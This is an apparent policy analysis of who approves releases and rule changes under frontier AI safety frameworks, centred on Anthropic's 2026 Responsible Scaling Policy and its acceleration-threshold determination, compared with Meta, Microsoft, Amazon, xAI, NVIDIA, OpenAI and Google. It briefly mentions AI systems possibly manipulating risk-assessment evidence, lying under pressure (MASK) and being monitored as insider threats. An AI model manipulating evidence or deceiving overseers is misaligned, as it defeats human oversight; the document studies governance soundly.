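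The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a small group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. According to a Register article quoted in Tsai's *Anthropic S-1* (2026), the Trust can appoint a majority of the board, while Anthropic's seven co-founders keep 50.1% of the votes on shareholder matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the company's prospectus that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely, and that they and the employees together can overrule the Trust. If so, the Trust's consent is a check only as long as the founders tolerate it. Mowshowitz considered the Trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

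In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Trust the power to require an external review of a Risk Report and made the choice of reviewers subject to the Trust's approval. The Trust can't veto an ordinary release.

| Decision | Who approves | Who else has a role |
|---|---|---|
| Accept an ordinary Risk Report and the plans that depend on it | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Staff comment first; the board and the Trust hear afterwards |
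| Accept a Risk Report in which marginal risk plays a major role | The board and the Trust, as well as the two executives | Staff comment first |
| Choose external reviewers | The Trust | Anthropic consults the board |
| Find that redactions make the public report impossible to assess | Any one of the four | Employees who have read the full report can object |
| Change the policy | The board | The two executives propose the change; the board consults the Trust |

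Anthropic can start using a new model internally between Risk Reports. If it determines that the model significantly increases the risks from misalignment or automated research, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. The next Risk Report must discuss how the company made the decision and whether it still looks reasonable. The policy doesn't require Anthropic to notify the board or the Trust before it starts using the model, although regular briefings might give the Trust some warning.

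### Claude Opus 4 and the safety levels

Before 2026, Anthropic tied each capability threshold to a set of safeguards called an AI Safety Level (ASL) Standard. It promised not to train or release a model without the safeguards required for its capabilities.

The first version of the policy, from 2023, also had a safety buffer that allowed for a sixfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the methods. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this buffer, because it could not make confident predictions with its techniques. It dropped the number and decided against having the board approve tests in advance, since the most accurate tests changed too often. Staff now had to make a positive case that a model was far enough below each threshold.

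In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It had ruled this out for every earlier model. In a small trial, people who used Opus 4 to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high as people who had only the internet. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, and it ruled out a need for the next level, ASL-4.

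Anthropic released Opus 4 on 22 May with ASL-3 safeguards, the first time it had used them. They included filters to block dangerous questions and answers about such weapons, and tighter security for the model's weights. The company called the step precautionary because it applied the stricter standard before finding out whether the model needed it. But without a convincing case that Opus 4 was below the threshold, Anthropic's own policy required it to either upgrade the safeguards or hold the model back.

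Under the rules at the time, the decision belonged to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, then Jared Kaplan, also a co-founder. They had to share their decision with the board and the Trust before going ahead. Under version 3.4, they are to share it promptly after they approve a Risk Report, which may leave the board and the Trust less time to object.

Eight days before the launch, Anthropic had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard it was about to apply. The standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as an employee skilled enough to steal a model. Anthropic argued that the danger from weapons came mainly from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards, and that few employees were capable of theft. This argument is plausible for this threshold, but the timing is a reason for suspicion, and outsiders can't tell whether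 Anthropic could have met the earlier standard.

The scheme was harder to apply to AI research. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, the research threshold then in force. It added that ruling out the threshold with confidence was becoming "increasingly difficult" and depended on judgements more subjective than it would like. It had already promised a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold.

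### What version 3 changed

Two weeks later, version 3.0 made such reports a regular requirement. In each Risk Report, Anthropic must cover current risks, review earlier decisions, and disclose where it departed from the safeguards it had described. It must also acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if other companies' models are just as dangerous.

Anthropic kept ASL-3 safeguards as a minimum for models that can help novices make chemical or biological weapons. For more advanced abilities, it no longer specifies a safety level in advance. For each threshold, it now lists what it plans to do and what it thinks every leading developer should do. It promises to carry out its own plans but does not commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

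Anthropic gave a collective-action argument for the change. It said that the total risk depends on several companies, so if one pauses while the others continue with weak protections, the world may become less safe. The least careful developers would then set the pace of development, and the company that paused could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

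Version 3 also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals with target dates. Anthropic grades its own progress, and the goals are "not hard commitments". One goal was to build an automated system for finding jailbreaks, which are methods of getting past a model's safeguards. The system had to work at least as well as all the participants in Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find flaws. The company set this goal in February with a target of 1 January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed it on 6 October, after comparing the system with several months of bug bounties for its biological weapons filters.

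The policy requires external review only when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model (one that has crossed the AI research threshold) and its public version omits information that readers need to judge the risk. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They receive almost the whole report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to publish their views within 30 days, so their criticism may arrive after the decision. Anthropic would like reviewers to finish before the board and the Trust consider the report, but does not yet require it.

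Under this compulsory procedure, Anthropic can restrict reviewers only to protect confidential information, but a review outside it can have weaker terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could veto or redact their work. Anthropic made no redactions, and they did not change any of their conclusions during its checks. They described their review as relatively lightweight, and they relied solely on the internal report.

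### The marginal-risk rule

Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to what other companies' models already make possible. Suppose the chance of a catastrophic biological attack is 1 in 1,000 a year before anyone releases a model that can help attackers. A rival then releases one with weak safeguards, and the chance rises to 10 in 1,000. Anthropic releases an equally capable model with better safeguards, and the chance rises to 11 in 1,000. The marginal risk of Anthropic's release is 1 in 1,000. Without the rival's model, the same release might have raised the chance from 1 to 8 in 1,000, because attackers would have had no other such model to use.

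The rival can make the same argument. If it withdrew its model while Anthropic's stayed available, the chance would fall only from 11 to 8 in 1,000. Together the two models add 10 in 1,000, but the companies' marginal figures, 1 and 3, add up to 4, so neither company's calculation includes the other 6.

If Anthropic considers the industry-wide risk high and justifies going ahead partly by marginal risk, the Risk Report must compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors. The report must also set out the benefits of continuing and what Anthropic has done to alert the public and push for regulation. If marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report.

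This rule gives two more bodies a veto over the decisions for which commercial pressure is likely to be strongest. Its weak point is that the policy doesn't assign anyone to decide whether marginal risk has played "a major role". The Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgement calls about how the policy applies, so the officer may decide whether this limit on their own power applies. The board and the Trust still receive the report and could object, but only after the two executives have approved it.

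### Did Anthropic weaken a binding trigger?

Critics of version 3 have a strong argument based on its text. Under the old policy, Anthropic applied a particular set of safeguards to Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached a threshold. Now, when Anthropic finds that a model has crossed a threshold, it responds with its own plans and a public argument, and the plans can fall short of what the company itself thinks safety requires.

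The gap between what Anthropic recommends for developers and what it promises to do itself is large at the AI research threshold. It recommends that developers protect their models against even well-resourced attackers and have controls strong enough to stop malicious insiders "up to and including the company's CEO". For itself, it promises ambitious security research, monitoring of its AI development, and tests of its models and safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive can therefore approve work at this threshold without the recommended controls on chief executives in place.

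In Anthropic's defence, a company that promises to stop regardless of what rivals do may break that promise the first time it is seriously tested, and METR's original 2023 proposal also allowed for exceptions. Version 3 loosens what Anthropic must do at a threshold, but it requires a published explanation and adds the board and the Trust to those who must agree when marginal risk plays a major role.

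But Anthropic gave up the firmer promise before the situation that was supposed to make it unworkable had arisen. It could have kept the old rule and allowed an exception, with board and Trust approval, once a competitor had released a dangerous model. Anthropic described the pressure to finish difficult work on time as one of the old policy's successes, and it hopes the roadmap will create the same pressure. That pressure will be weaker if embarrassment is the only consequence of missing a goal.

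Without fixed safeguards, much depends on the quality of the Risk Reports. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the AI research section of the February report and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of the evidence was a survey on how staff used the models, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, its coarse questions and the way they were framed. The argument also did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of the reports, was more favourable to the August edition in *Anthropic Risk Report*. He found that Anthropic was disclosing a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that it could have kept private.

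### How fast is too fast?

The threshold covers AI that fully automates or dramatically speeds up research in fields where rapid progress could threaten international security. For now, Anthropic assesses only AI research. It considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also does so if AI progress has doubled in speed, automation plausibly explains much of the doubling, and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

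Doubling the pace means making two years' worth of progress in one. Suppose a normal year brings three times as much computing power and methods that are three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years bring 9 × 9 = 81, so doubling the pace requires roughly an 81-fold gain in a single year. Doubling researchers' productivity is different, because twice as much research may produce less than twice as much progress.

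Anthropic compares the current pace with both the pace it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest pace it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. It can count a doubling it has observed or one it expects.

The company has rewritten this definition twice since February. In version 3.0, it asked whether a model could compress two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. In April, it clarified that this meant progress in AI, not researchers' productivity. In July, it excluded cases in which AI tools only make up for a slowdown elsewhere. For example, suppose easy improvements are running out and the pace of progress would halve without AI tools. If the tools restore the normal pace, they have doubled the speed of progress, but Anthropic would not consider the threshold met.

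Anthropic said it wanted the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI at an accelerating rate. A steady overall pace would not show that. The July change still made the threshold harder to reach, and it took effect on 8 July, a week before the date on which the August Risk Report assessed the company's models.

### The August report and METR's objections

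In August Anthropic concluded that it had not met the threshold, although SiliconANGLE quoted the company as saying it was "less confident in this assessment" than before. The public version of the report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reported that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and that the company thought this more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote privately that it "seems plausible" the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private report that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

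In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed what it called the "early warning threshold". These judgments are compatible because an early warning threshold should be crossed before the risk becomes high.

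Anthropic's public conclusion was defensible. Zinner (2026) noted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by 15 July. But the public report left out the uncertainty. Its readers would have thought that Anthropic was comfortably below two, while the people who approved it had a version in which the result was almost too close to call. In its policy, Anthropic promises that these reports will be "direct, candid, and informative".

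Some employees could have noticed the difference, because Anthropic must share the full report with at least 200 of them. Until July, it promised the full text to all staff with regular clearance. It narrowed access partly because some of the information most relevant to the risks was highly sensitive.

The August report also has a section in which Claude reviews the company's assessment of misalignment risk. Its review could catch mistakes that people miss. But Anthropic warns in its recommendations that once AI does much of the analysis behind a risk assessment, the developer must consider whether AI systems have manipulated the evidence.

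On the same day as its review, METR published a broader study based on Anthropic's internal data and interviews with Anthropic staff. Most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times and reports that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further.

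This is close to Anthropic's test, but METR measured one kind of task against one earlier period, whereas the policy concerns AI abilities as a whole and uses two baselines. Based on the study and the policy, Ajeya Cotra of METR nevertheless thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz pointed out that the public evidence looks weaker because it leaves out Anthropic's newest internal models. Including them raised one estimate of the acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

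Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster, which is a serious reason when the danger is the speed of AI progress. METR was at least free to publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose the redactions.

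### The determination of 10 November

Anthropic announced in a document for investors that it had met the threshold. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing companies make before selling shares to the public, warned on 26 October that Anthropic might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November the company added that this had already occurred and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it stated that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold".

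Anthropic based this on the progress it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, it had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner argues that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

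A determination based on expected acceleration can come early enough to be useful, whereas Google's comparable threshold depends on acceleration that has already happened. But forecasts are harder for outsiders to examine than results, and Anthropic redacted its forecasts for future models. The filing doesn't specify which models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when.

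It is also unclear who made the determination. The policy says only that "we" determine whether the threshold is met. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decisions on risk assessments, so they probably made this one. But the procedure for consulting staff and informing the board and the Trust applies to Risk Reports, and Anthropic had not yet published one containing this finding. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. In the filing, Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications" and would publish more.

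### What the determination triggered

The finding triggered Anthropic's plans for this threshold, some of which were already under way, but did not automatically stop training or releases. The company had launched its ambitious security research projects by April. It had completed its automated search for jailbreaks in October, at least for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic also plans to keep records of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for threats from employees and models, a state it calls "eyes on everything".

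The plans include external review of the Risk Reports. But the strict procedure, which guarantees access and publication, applies only if Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, defined as one that has crossed the threshold. Anthropic has found that it met the threshold through expected progress, but has not found that any particular model crossed it. On a narrow reading, it therefore has no highly capable model, and the strict procedure does not yet apply. The same question affects Anthropic's commitments about competitors, which also depend on that term. The Responsible Scaling Officer would normally settle this question.

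A more noticeable response came on 30 November, when Amodei called for laws to slow the most advanced AI development. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026), quoting TechCrunch, reported that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

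Amodei presented the company's actions as voluntary first steps towards the laws he was proposing. Anthropic's plans for the research threshold don't require a delay, although the policy leaves the company free to pause. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did too. The delay is some evidence against that view, but it is short, and Anthropic can choose to end it because it is voluntary.

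In the same essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected a general halt to AI development, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. If Anthropic justifies its next training run this way, it will be relying partly on what others would do if it didn't proceed. That comes close to a marginal-risk argument, so the board and the Trust would have good grounds to ask for a vote. But if the two executives decide that it isn't a marginal-risk argument, they can approve the run themselves.

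## Whom do other developers name as the approver?

Meta and Microsoft leave the final decision to executives, Amazon leaves it to "senior leadership", and NVIDIA sends its riskiest models to a committee. xAI, which now does business as SpaceXAI, doesn't name an approver. None of the five assigns approval of ordinary releases to its board.

Their policies date from 2025 and 2026. Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* and the chipmaker NVIDIA's *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) are from 2025. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which shares its title with an OpenAI document, came out in February 2026, and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* in April 2026. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) took effect on 30 June.

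| Developer | Who assesses the model? | Who approves? | Board's role | Responsible person or office | Promise at a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Staff, with outside experts as needed | An unnamed "governance function" | Some directors sit on an advisory council | None named | No external release until the residual risk is acceptable |
| OpenAI | Staff, then the Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designee | Can reverse decisions | Chief executive | Safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical |
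| Anthropic | Staff, usually with outside comments | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Must approve if marginal risk plays a major role | Responsible Scaling Officer | Carry out its own plans and publish its reasoning |
| Meta | Staff, with outside experts where appropriate | Chief AI Officer or, in one passage, the Director of Alignment and Risk | Oversees product and regulatory compliance | Both officers | No release until safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
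| Microsoft | Staff, with qualified outsiders where appropriate | "Executive Officers" in charge of AI governance, or their delegates | Oversight | The same executives, without job titles | Safeguards before release, and a pause if they are not enough |
| Amazon | An evaluation team | "Senior leadership" | None stated | None named as approver | No public release without safeguards |
| xAI | Not specified | Nobody named | None stated | Unnamed "risk owners" | Proceed only if the risks are acceptable |
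| NVIDIA | Product teams | An independent committee, for the riskiest class | None in the approval rule | AI ethics committee, as an example | A detailed risk assessment that the committee approves |

Executives are the most common approvers. When an executive approves the response, outsiders know whom to question afterwards, but that executive may be responsible for releasing products as well as for safety. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommends that OpenAI remove its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group, which would make the group an approver rather than a reviewer. A committee is harder for one ambitious person to dominate, but its members can more easily avoid blame.

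Companies could improve their risk governance by copying one another. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published frameworks and found a median of 20% for risk governance, while a framework combining the best practices already in use would have scored 75%. The gap was wider than for any other part of risk management, possibly because companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, while analyzing AI risks still requires new methods. Companies can write down who may refuse a launch without waiting for those methods.

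### Meta's two officers

Meta has one of the clearest arrangements. For each frontier model, staff pick a "reference class" of comparable models and use it to predict the new model's capabilities. They track the new model's performance during development, and certain results trigger further tests. This trigger is Meta's nearest equivalent to an alert threshold, although it has no fixed score.

Staff usually test a version of the model without safeguards. Based on the results, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign it one of three risk levels. A model is High if releasing it could "substantially contribute" to one of Meta's catastrophic scenarios. In one of these, AI finds and exploits flaws in popular software that would take human experts at least a month to find, and does it at far lower cost. A model is Critical if continuing to develop it could contribute to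 such a scenario, or if its release could uniquely enable one and Meta can't reduce that risk.

For a High or Critical model, staff add safeguards and assess the residual risk. The research or product teams review that assessment, with reviewers from other departments as needed. One of the two officers can then ask for more tests, require stronger safeguards or approve the release.

Meta describes this last step in two ways. In its account of deployment decisions, the Chief AI Officer "or" the Director can approve a model. In its section on accountability, the Director manages the process and the Chief AI Officer, who is the Director's boss, must approve a release.

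Under either passage, the Chief AI Officer can approve a release even if the Director wants more testing, whereas Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer can block a release. If the Director wants to launch and the Chief AI Officer objects, the release can go ahead under the first passage but not the second. Meta probably intends the second, since it would be odd for a subordinate to overrule a supervisor. The Director has more influence earlier, because the two officers assign the risk level together.

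The Future of Life Institute complained that updated frameworks, including Meta's and xAI's, sometimes lack "clear decision authority". This is harsh on Meta, because although the two passages need reconciling, they leave only two possible approvers, and both offices are publicly known.

Meta also has checks on the two officers. A separate governance team periodically reviews how the company manages risk, and the board oversees compliance. Meta promises to publish a preparedness report for each frontier release, explaining its decision and the internal process that led to the model being recommended. It is also developing a procedure for employees to report breaches of the framework, anonymously if they choose. These employee reports will ultimately go to the governance team, the Chief AI Officer and the Director, even when they concern a model that the Chief AI Officer approved.

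The promises are looser for development than for release. Meta will tighten access to a Critical model's weights only as far as "technically feasible and commercially practicable", and one or both of the officers will oversee the work. It may keep developing the model if it has finished its risk assessments and shown that safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower. In the previous version, which METR quotes, Meta wrote that it would "stop development" of a Critical model whose risk it could not mitigate. Under the new rule, development could still stop, but only if someone judges that the safeguards have failed.

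### SpaceXAI's unnamed risk owners

xAI's written commitment is broader than Amazon's because it covers development as well as release. The company says it will develop, sell or use a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable, with a margin for safety. It also says that the final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence", but its framework doesn't assign that decision to an executive, a committee or the board.

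The closest xAI comes to naming a responsible person is the "risk owner", who has to reduce assigned risks and watch for serious incidents. xAI doesn't disclose who the risk owners are, whom they report to or whether they can stop a launch. If a risk owner objected to a release and a more senior colleague declared the risk acceptable, the company would still have kept its promise, because xAI doesn't specify whose judgment counts.

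xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), from December, also made risk owners responsible for periodic audits of whether the company was following the framework. The June version, from six months later, refers instead to legal and compliance reviews, without saying who carries them out.

The December version also set two numerical limits for release, and the June framework contains neither. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. The second limit was very lenient, but a fixed limit partly makes up for an unnamed approver, because anyone who sees the score can tell whether the company followed its own rule.

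### Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA

As an early warning, Microsoft runs general tests of abilities such as reasoning and software engineering at several points during training and before release, then at least every six months. If a model does well enough to count as frontier, staff test it for specific dangers and rate each one low, medium, high or critical. A model with a high or critical rating needs more safeguards and a new assessment. Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it can't reduce a risk enough.

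Staff then send the executives a recommendation, in which they have to argue that the remaining risk is low or medium, that the benefits outweigh it, and that customers can use the model securely. The executives, or their delegates, make the final decision. Microsoft also asks them to judge whether staff made "a good faith attempt" to find out what the model could do. This is useful because an approver who looks only at the conclusion may miss that the tests were too easy. As with OpenAI's designee, the framework doesn't limit who the delegate can be.

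The executives also have little guidance on two of the five dangers Microsoft tracks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The company has not defined low, medium, high or critical risk for either, and is still working out what level of risk is acceptable. The framework names one specific office, the Chief Responsible AI Officer, but only as the reviewer of changes to Microsoft's practices. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) names the officer as Natasha Crampton. She may also be one of the executives who approve models, but the framework doesn't say so.

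Amazon comes closer than most developers to requiring approval of a response plan as well as a release. If a model exceeds one of Amazon's thresholds, the testing team tells the senior vice-president in charge of building the model, the Chief Security Officer and legal counsel. "Senior leadership" then reviews the plan for safeguards and for checking that they work, and must approve the safeguards before deployment. It also reviews the test results for the finished safeguards when deciding whether to launch.

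Amazon doesn't define "senior leadership." The term probably includes the people who receive the report, in which case the head of the team that built the model helps decide whether it is safe enough. The security chief and the lawyer may balance that person's influence, but Amazon has no published rule for resolving disagreements among them. Amazon also ties approval to deployment. It promises not to release a model whose risks it can't control, but it doesn't promise to stop training one.

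NVIDIA sorts its AI products into five classes according to their intended use, abilities and how independently they act. The highest of the three scores sets the class. Frontier models belong in the top class, which requires a detailed risk assessment and the approval of an independent committee, such as NVIDIA's AI ethics committee. The head of the business unit approves products in the class below.

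NVIDIA can move a model down a class by testing it for a narrow purpose and technically restricting it to that purpose. This makes sense for a model that can only sort images in a warehouse. But it also moves approval from the independent committee to a manager who has a product to sell, so someone else should check that the restriction works. Simkin and colleagues don't specify who checks this.

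The risk assessment itself scores each hazard from 1 to 64:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency runs from 1 to 4, and each of the other factors from 0.5 to 2, with higher numbers for hazards that are harder to detect or predict. Duration and speed together represent severity. The formula does not include the number of people harmed, so a permanent, sudden accident that injures one person scores as high as one that kills thousands, if the other factors are equal. An ethics committee would need to consider much more than the score. NVIDIA's example assessment starts with a score of 49, which the published formula can't produce because no possible score falls between 48 and 64.

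It is unclear how often the committee has had to decide on a frontier model. In August 2025, NVIDIA said it wasn't developing any. On its page for *Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B-A55B*, a language model it worked on until April 2026, it describes the model as "frontier-scale". Both statements may be true, because NVIDIA defines a frontier model as one that exceeds the most advanced models in existence. But a model also belongs in the top class if it has a wide variety of undefined abilities, and a large general-purpose language model probably does. Restricting Nemotron to a narrow purpose would move it down a class, but that is difficult because anyone can download its weights.

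### Smaller and Chinese developers

Cohere, G42, Naver and Magic have also published safety policies. Of the four, according to METR's December 2025 comparison, only G42, based in Abu Dhabi, had capability thresholds and conditions for halting both release and development. Magic, an American coding company, had thresholds and conditions for halting development. Naver, of South Korea, had conditions for halting release but no capability thresholds. Canada's Cohere had none of these and focused on harms such as malware and discriminatory outputs. A policy without a capability threshold may still require someone to approve a release, but it doesn't set out a response for when a model becomes dangerously capable.

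METR found provisions for accountability in all twelve policies it examined, including these four. Its standard was low, because it counted intentions to set up internal or external oversight, and xAI met it without naming an approver.

METR's list of twelve companies included no Chinese developer. In the same month, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, two of China's leading developers, an F for their safety frameworks, compared with a D+ for Meta. The grades don't show who at each company decides when to release a model.

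### What Amazon and SpaceXAI found

Amazon tested its Nova Premier model against its thresholds for weapons, hacking and automated AI research, and concluded that the model was safe for public release.

SpaceXAI's results are harder to interpret. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the launch of Grok 4.5 on 8 July, and SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) is dated six days later. The company describes the model's knowledge of biology and chemistry as "solid but sub-threshold". It gives the scores, including 65.5% on a test of practical virology, but not the threshold. It also says the results indicate that the model would be of limited help to someone who already has training. OpenAI's High threshold and Amazon's weapons threshold mainly concern people without such expertise, who may gain much more from the same model.

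Grok 4.5 would probably have passed the numerical conditions that xAI had dropped. With its safeguards on, it failed to refuse about 2% of dangerous biology questions and 3% of dangerous chemistry questions. The old limit was 5%, though it may have applied to a different set of questions. On a modified version of MASK, the model was dishonest less than 1% of the time. SpaceXAI now calls that score "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result".

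xAI came close to describing a hacking threshold that models had already crossed. In December 2025 it said that its models remained below the level of a human professional, so it relied on training them to refuse criminal requests. In June 2026 it wrote that frontier models connected to suitable tools could already give "meaningful uplift" in developing and carrying out attacks. Under Microsoft's framework, a model that gives less skilled attackers meaningful help with highly disruptive attacks is rated high, and executives have to approve its safeguards. xAI listed its own safeguards, including refusal training, filters and monitoring, but its framework had no hacking threshold. A week after that framework took effect, xAI launched Grok 4.5, which scored 80.4% on a test of reproducing known software flaws, close to the 83.6% of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model card doesn't name anyone who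 approved the release.

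## How are response plans and safety frameworks revised, and who approves the change?

Anthropic's board must approve every change to the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Google DeepMind and OpenAI promise to review their frameworks at least once a year, but neither clearly names the person or body that approves the changes.

A developer can revise its framework, which changes how it makes decisions about all its models. It can also change a threshold, and with it which models it treats as dangerous. Or it can revise the response plan or safety case for a single model, perhaps because attackers have found a way around a filter.

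The power to change a threshold can matter as much as the power to apply it. Suppose the invented company treats any model that scores 80 or higher as dangerous. A new model scores 82, and the safety council uses its veto to block the release. If the chief executive can raise the threshold to 85, the model falls below it and the council's veto no longer applies.

A company can sometimes change what a rule requires by reinterpreting it instead of amending it. If Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer reads a term such as "highly capable" narrowly, the company can escape a duty without the board vote and changelog entry that an amendment would involve.

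### Who may change the rules

Google DeepMind reviews its framework at least yearly, and unnamed governance bodies review the result. It has published a new version every seven to nine months. One of those revisions removed the names of the three councils that might have approved response plans, and outsiders don't know who approved the removal.

OpenAI is more specific about how it revises its Frontier Governance Framework, the document it wrote for regulators. The Safety Advisory Group, the general counsel, executive leadership, and the heads of safety systems, preparedness, information security and compliance can propose changes. This is useful because someone who works on safety can start a revision without first persuading the chief executive. The legal department then runs the process and decides which updates the framework needs.

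OpenAI sends material updates "for oversight" to both the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and the directors of OpenAI Ireland. It calls this its "update and approval process" but doesn't say who gives the approval. The directors apparently don't have to consent to a change, and they may see it only after it has taken effect. OpenAI also doesn't define "material", so whoever decides that a change is minor can keep it from both groups.

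The company promises to publish material changes, and its reasons for them, in a changelog within 30 days. It could therefore amend a rule on the first of the month, release a model under the new rule on the fifth, and not disclose the amendment until the end of the month.

The High and Critical thresholds are in the Preparedness Framework, a separate document. OpenAI's Leadership makes all final decisions under the framework, so the chief executive or a designee presumably also approves changes to it. In that case, the same person can set the standard for safeguards and decide whether a model's safeguards meet it.

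Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must publish the new version on or before the day it takes effect and record what changed. The Trust can advise but not veto, although its power to appoint directors gives the board a reason to listen. The proposal stage is the weak point, because an employee who thinks a threshold is too lax has to convince the two executives who also approve the company's risk findings.

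The Frontier Safety Roadmap, where Anthropic keeps its goals for better safeguards, is easier to change because the policy has no rule for approving changes to it. Anthropic says only that it will "strive to avoid" lowering goals simply because it can't meet them, and that it will discuss any changes in its Risk Reports.

### Revising the plan for one model

Safety cases go out of date because models gain new tools, users find new techniques and companies change their safeguards. Google DeepMind sends a safety case back to its governance function if monitoring after release leads to a material change. For models covered by European law, OpenAI updates its Model Report when it has reason to believe that something has materially undermined its grounds for accepting the risk. Examples include further training that changes what the model can do, riskier uses of the model inside OpenAI, and a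 serious incident.

Even without such a trigger, OpenAI considers every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It can skip the update if the model's abilities haven't materially changed, if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the European code, or if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model within a month. The last exception avoids rewriting a report that is about to become irrelevant, but the framework has no rule for what happens if the new model is late. It also doesn't name anyone who must approve a revised report.

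Between Risk Reports, Anthropic can keep its safeguards as the last report described them, or change them, track the differences and disclose the important ones, usually in the next report. Lasting changes should not significantly increase the risk. Since reports come out every three to six months, outsiders may not learn of a change for half a year. The new report then needs the usual approval from the two executives, so the board doesn't normally have to approve changes to a model's safeguards, though it must approve any change to the policy.

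A revised report is most useful when readers can still see the earlier results. OpenAI (2026) added a dated note to its Astra system card on 22 September, nearly three weeks after the release, explaining that it had updated some of its alignment tests. It put Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix, so readers can tell whether the test or the model changed.

### Five versions in 134 days

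Anthropic published versions 3.0 to 3.4 of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. It had amended the policy only three times in the previous 29 months. The classification in the last column is an interpretation, since Anthropic doesn't label its changes this way.

| Version | Main changes | Tighter or looser? |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 (24 February) | Replaced most fixed safeguards with the company's own plans; introduced Risk Reports and the roadmap | Looser on safeguards, tighter on disclosure |
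| 3.1 (2 April) | Clarified the AI research threshold and the use of staff comments; added that Anthropic may pause even where its commitments about competitors don't apply | Mostly neutral |
| 3.2 (29 April) | Let the Trust demand external reviews and approve the reviewers; guaranteed it regular briefings | Tighter |
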